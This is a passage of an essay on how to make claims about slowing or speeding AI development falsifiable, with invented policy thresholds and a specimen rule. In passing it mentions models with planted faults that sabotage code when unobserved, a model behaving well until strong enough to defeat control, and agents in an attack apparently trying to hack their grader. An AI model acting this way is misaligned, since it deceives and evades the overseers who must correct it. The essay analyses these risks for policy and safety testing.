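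| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes, for access to models on company computers | Little evidence | No, it restricted deployment |
| Chip controls on China | Partly, with smuggling and loopholes | Yes, Chinese developers sought substitutes | No, it targeted followers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, in a small and open field | Yes, through lasting containment rules | Unknown |

The AI halts that were easiest to carry out were far too short for their effects to be measured. Every frontier company would have to stop for about two and a half months, seven times as long as OpenAI's September pause, before the Epoch index fell outside the error range of a single recent score. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but it also involves only one company. A company that can stop for eleven days may be unable to stop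 for eleven weeks, particularly if its competitors continue.

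## What evidence would count against each side

Both sides could keep their views after OpenAI's pauses because neither had written down beforehand what result would change its mind. Supporters of a slowdown could say that eleven days were too few to show anything, and opponents could say that nothing measurable had happened.

The philosopher Karl Popper insisted that in science "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that people could make. Einstein's theory and Newton's, for example, predicted different shifts in the apparent positions of stars near the Sun, so at least one of them had to fail when Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919. Psychoanalysis could not be tested this way, as the Internet Encyclopedia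 of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, because it could account equally well for a man who drowns a child and a man who risks his life to save one.

A failed prediction doesn't always show which belief was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that nobody can test a claim without relying on other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was the cause, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist and Newton's theory was wrong.

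Someone whose favoured slowdown fails can similarly say it was not a real pause. Popper accepted such defences if they led to new predictions that could fail. "The companies hid some of their research" is a fair defence if auditors can look for the missing chip-hours and the person offering it will drop it if they find none.

### Five claims in the case for slowing

The case for slowing AI consists of five claims, and each matters only if the ones before it are true. First, a rule must reduce the input it restricts. Second, this must make capability grow more slowly. Third, the extra time must produce safety work that would not otherwise have been done by the time AI reached the same capability. Fourth, that work must reduce the risk. Fifth, the reduction in risk must outweigh the harm from the delay. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are,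 should give all five together about a 33% chance.

The table applies them to the invented rule from earlier, which limits capabilities research to 15% of each large company's compute from July 2027 to June 2029. The thresholds, also invented, are based on the assumptions that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would otherwise rise by 14 points a year and that supporters expect the rule to halve this rate. Counting starts in January 2027, when legislators publish the bill, so that companies rushing to finish work before the rule begins can't make it look more effective than it is.

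| Claim | Measure | Expected if true | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule cuts research compute | Capabilities research as a share of audited chip-hours | 15% or less | December 2027 | More than 21% across all the companies |
| Capability grows more slowly | Best index score, including unreleased models | A gain of 21 points | June 2029 | A gain of 28 points or more |
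| The time produces extra safety work | Planted faults that outside auditors find, out of 50 | 45 | When the index has gained 15 points, or June 2029 at the latest | 35 or fewer |
| Risk falls | Serious unauthorised actions per million hours of agent work | Half the January 2027 rate | June 2029 | No fall |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Expected lives saved minus lives lost to delay | Above zero | First estimate in 2029, final one in 2034 | Below zero |

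The limit on research compute has a margin of six percentage points because the auditors' error could be that large. Even full compliance might not keep research below its old level for long. A company that cut capabilities research from 64% of its chips to 15% would reduce it by a factor of 4.3, but if its total supply of chips tripled every year, research would return to its old level after 16 months. It would still be far below what it would have been without the rule, so the two sides should agree in advance whether to compare research with its old level or with its expected level without the rule.

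If the index rose by 28 points, the forecast that the rule halves progress would be wrong, but the rule could still have slowed progress by a smaller amount.

Supporters of a slowdown have given the least attention to measuring what the extra time produces. They often count researchers, papers or the share of compute that goes to safety, but a company could double all of these and learn nothing useful. A better measure would be a blind test in which one team trains models with hidden faults, such as a habit of sabotaging code when nobody seems to be checking, and outside auditors try to find them. If the auditors' true success rate were 70%, they would find 45 or more of 50 faults less than one time in a thousand, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a score. The faults would have to get harder to find as models improved.

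Other useful measures include how often monitoring software catches an agent breaking its instructions and how quickly staff can shut down a job in a surprise drill. A company could also publish predictions of how its next model will behave, for outsiders to compare with what the model does.

Safety work should be measured at a given capability level instead of on a given date. On the assumptions above, the index would gain 15 points by about the end of January 2028 without the rule and by late August 2028 with it. If auditors found 45 faults in August using only methods that existed in January, the extra seven months would have contributed nothing.

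The harm from delay is easier to estimate than the benefit. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Two years at half pace would put AI one year behind. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths in that year, the delay would lead to 6.2 million more deaths, or about 0.075% of the world's population. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation, even without counting future generations.

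How demanding that is depends on the size of the initial risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. To justify the delay, the rule would have to remove less than half a percent of the risk that the concerned group sees, but more than 60% of the risk that the sceptics see. The two groups could therefore agree about how the rule affected AI progress and still disagree about whether it was worth the delay.

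### Four claims in the case for speed

Accelerationists' practical arguments also depend on claims that they could state precisely enough to test. These thresholds are again invented.

| Claim | Measure | Expected if true | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Time from a drug idea to an approved treatment, with the newest models and with year-old ones | At least six months shorter with the newest | 2034 | No difference |
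| Competition improves safety | Safety testing and serious incidents per release, when a rival is close and when it isn't | Fewer incidents when a rival is close | 2029 | A fifth less testing and no fall in incidents |
| People catch and repair harms in time | Share of serious faults fixed before they do $100 million of damage | At least 95% | Each December | Less than 95%, or the same fault in three successive models |
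| Pauses only help rivals | The slowed country's lead, in months of progress at the old pace | A six-month lead disappears | One year into a slowdown | A lead of four months or more |

The medical test compares new models with year-old ones because most proposed limits would let people keep using existing models. Laboratories with the newest models might also be richer, which would bias the comparison. An AI company could avoid this by giving early access to a randomly chosen half of 200 volunteer laboratories. Approvals take years, but the time to the first human trial would give an earlier result.

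The claim about competition is especially worth testing because the two sides expect opposite results. Accelerationists expect customers to abandon unsafe products, while their opponents expect companies to skip tests when a rival is about to overtake them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize give the fullest defence of catching harms as they appear. They argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them. They expect AI to pass through a long stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They say Microsoft is already in that position, since nobody can easily switch it off and it can't conquer anyone.

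An irreversible disaster would refute the claim that serious faults can be repaired in time, but too late for anyone to use the result, so its supporters should name an earlier warning sign. They could compare how long a serious fault takes to repair with how long it takes to do major damage. Suppose repair takes 10 days and damage takes 60, and a year later the figures are 20 and 30. Repairs still arrive in time, but if the repair time doubles and the damage time halves again over the next year, repair will take 40 days and damage only 15. Accelerationists who rely on repair should agree to change their minds before repair takes longer than damage.

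The claim that pauses only help rivals also implies a specific result. Suppose the US is six months ahead of China and runs at half speed for a year. If China kept its full speed, it would make 12 months of progress while the US made six, closing the gap. If China ran at two-thirds speed, the US would still be four months ahead. Two-thirds is the highest speed implied by the AI Futures Project's estimates for China if the US stopped completely, though China might do better while it still had improving American models to copy. A four-month lead is nearly five points on the Epoch index, about the smallest gap detectable from a single pair of scores.

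### Predictions that forbid nothing

The founders of e/acc say they follow the "will of the universe". No observation could contradict this, because anything that happens would count as the universe's will. Some of their other statements are closer to testable. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* predicts that an adaptive system will outperform a centrally controlled one "on sufficiently long timescales", but it sets no deadline, so even a century in which controlled economies did better would not refute the prediction. The same text describes e/acc as having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and "faith" is a fair word for a belief that no evidence could refute.

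Popper criticised a similar pattern in Marxism. He objected that historicists, who believe that history moves towards a fixed end by its own laws, mistake trends for laws. A trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. He also distinguished a conditional prediction ("if X happens, Y will happen") from a prophecy ("Y will happen"), and thought that nobody could make reliable long-term prophecies about society. The founders could turn their prophecy into a conditional prediction by specifying a measurable outcome. For example, they could predict that if a country puts no limits on AI research, its output per worker will grow faster over the next ten years than that of similar countries with limits.

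A prediction of doom without a date has the same fault, because "AI will one day kill everyone" is compatible with any number of safe years. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a better claim because it is conditional. It would be false if someone built superintelligence by current methods and people survived. But if the claim is true, nobody would survive the test to learn from it.

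Barnett and colleagues therefore want the theory to predict something about weaker systems, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train models until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a colleague of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring to the office.

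The comparison works well for a model that nobody has seen misbehave, but less well after the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the attack as evidence of the alien goals they expected. Barnett and colleagues can answer that the agents were trying to hack their grader, a kind of cheating the three had already named as one of the most plausible risks. Both readings fit because neither side had published a prediction that the attack could contradict.

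Yudkowsky has argued that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Sometimes it is, as when anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing which corner will go first. But that prediction rests on having seen ice melt many times, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. A theory about how today's training methods shape a model's goals should imply something about today's models.

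The demand for falsifiability can become unfair. Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who puts the whole burden of proof on the other side and treats their own view as correct until the proof arrives. He had in mind two colleagues who dismissed the possibility of superintelligence this century. By their reasoning, he wrote, only building a superintelligence could refute them. But an equally stubborn opponent could treat superintelligence as achievable until someone proved it impossible. In the debate over pace, people make the same mistake when they treat "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" or "nobody has proved that AI is safe" as enough to settle the question.

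### Why survival proves little

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10% at full speed, and supporters of a slowdown say it has reduced the risk to 5%. Sceptics say the slowdown did nothing and the risk is still 10%. A year passes and everyone survives. The chance of this was 95% if the supporters are right and 90% if the sceptics are, so survival favours the supporters by

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 to 1

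Someone who started out undecided should now give the supporters a 51.4% chance of being right. This would rise to about 63% after ten safe years and reach 95% only after more than 50. With smaller annual risks, such as 2% against 1%, reaching 95% would take nearly 300 years.

For the same reason, a few safe years at full speed are weak evidence against warnings about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who takes increasing doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might be unsafe, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, reasoned like the patient when they argued that previous fears about smaller models had not come true.

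But people who sound the alarm can lose credibility, and how much depends on how confident they were. Someone who gave a 2% chance of disaster each year has lost very little after three safe years. Someone who gave a 90% chance of disaster within a year should lose a great deal after one safe year, because that outcome was ten times as likely if there was no risk. The essay also distinguishes dangers that grow, such as a rising dose, from dangers that don't. A prediction at every election that the winner will abolish democracy deserves less patience, because nothing makes it more likely each time. AI belongs in the growing category, because the models keep getting more capable.

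### What to measure instead

Smaller failures happen often enough to count. If serious incidents fell from 40 a year to 20 while AI use stayed the same, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But better monitoring finds more incidents, so reports can rise even when incidents don't. Planting faults and measuring the share that auditors catch can correct for this. Suppose auditors find 30 incidents in a year and catch half of the planted faults, which suggests about 60 incidents in all. If they find 36 the next year but catch 90% of the planted faults, the estimated total falls to about 40, even though reports rose.

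These figures tell us about the risk of catastrophe only if small and large failures have the same causes, so that preventing the first prevents the second, and if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Both assumptions would fail for a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to defeat human attempts to control it. Because incidents would then fall while the danger grew, a low incident rate is weaker evidence of safety than a high one is of danger.

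Forecasts can cover catastrophes directly, but nobody can score them in time. It is possible to score the same people on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accuracy on general questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The two groups had done equally well overall, so their scores give no reason to trust one of them more about long-term risk. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

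The institute's study of the concerned and sceptical groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Evidence that both sides accept may therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* is harsher about such numbers. AI researchers in one survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 14% on average, while individual estimates range from zero to near certainty. *Not Even Wrong* compares the researchers to cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%. The criticism is fair if someone treats the average as a measurement. Changes in a panel's estimates are more informative, provided the members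 record beforehand which audit results would change their estimates and by how much.

### A specimen policy

This version of the invented rule fills in every field and adds a registered forecast and a rule for ending.

| Field | Specimen policy |
|---|---|
| Purpose | More safety work before the index gains 15 points |
| Target and limit | Capabilities research, at most 15% of a company's compute in any month |
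| Parties | Companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counted together with their affiliates |
| Dates | Bill published 4 January 2027; in force 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2029 |
| Exemptions | Safety research, if the company publishes the results |
| Measurers | Two named auditors for compute, a separate team for planted faults, and a court for disputes |
| Capability test | The January 2027 version of the Epoch index, with private questions added, run on released and unreleased models |
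| Registered forecast | Published 4 January 2027 by 20 forecasters. Gain by 30 June 2029 without the rule: 35 points (80% range 28 to 45). With it: 21 points (15 to 27) |
| Permitted corrections | Rerun the forecast if an event outside the rule changes chip supply by more than 10% |
| Breach | A company above 21% must use all its compute for customers the next month, and the rule lasts a month longer, up to 12 months in total |
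| Early end | A foreign rival comes within two months of the US frontier |
| Renewal | One year at a time, only if the index has gained less than 28 points and auditors found at least 40 of the 50 planted faults |
| After the end | The limit rises to 30%, then 45%, then disappears, at six-month intervals |

The rule lasts longer after a breach because ending it then would reward companies for breaking it. The early end follows the AI Futures Project's suggestion that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The group also recommends private questions, which are harder for companies to train on.

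If the index gains 30 points, supporters may object that this was not a real slowdown. The audits would show whether the companies kept research below 15% of compute. If they did, the companies did what supporters had asked for, and the limit didn't have the effect supporters had predicted. Supporters could still propose a stricter rule, but it would need its own forecast. If the companies kept breaking the limit until the 12 extra months ran out, supporters would have to accept that a rule of this kind doesn't restrain companies.

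Another likely excuse is that progress would have been even faster without the rule. The registered forecast limits this excuse but can't remove it, since forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI and later ones might too. Real forecasts with and without a rule would also probably overlap, so a gain of, for example, 25 points might not show whether the rule had worked.

Supporters might also say that the safety researchers needed longer. Lifland could reasonably say this, since he wants a slowdown of many years. He would then need to name something that two years should achieve, because otherwise he could make the same excuse after ten.

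Opponents can make excuses too. If the index gains only 20 points, they might blame a shortage of chips, but the forecasters would already have corrected for any large shortage that the rule didn't cause. If they say the rule has put China ahead, we can check that claim against the measured lead. If nothing terrible happens, opponents may call the rule unnecessary and supporters may call it a success, but that outcome would be poor evidence for either claim.

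### Acting before the test

A government can have good reason to restrict AI before anyone has tested the restriction. When the possible harm is irreversible, decisive evidence may come too late to prevent it, and even a 5% chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Astral Codex Ten quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that "no one can foresee those futures" and that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how things hold together. He may be right about the stories, but if nobody can foresee the future, nobody can know it will be safe, so this ignorance doesn't favour developing AI at full speed.

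It doesn't favour every slowdown either. Popper wanted governments to change one thing at a time with a specific goal, so that people could notice unintended effects and correct them. Auditors can find out within about two years, without any catastrophe, whether a rule has cut research, slowed capability and produced better safety work. If they found only 35 of the 50 planted faults in August 2028, the people who fear AI most would have the strongest reason to demand a different rule, because this one would be using up time they believe is short.
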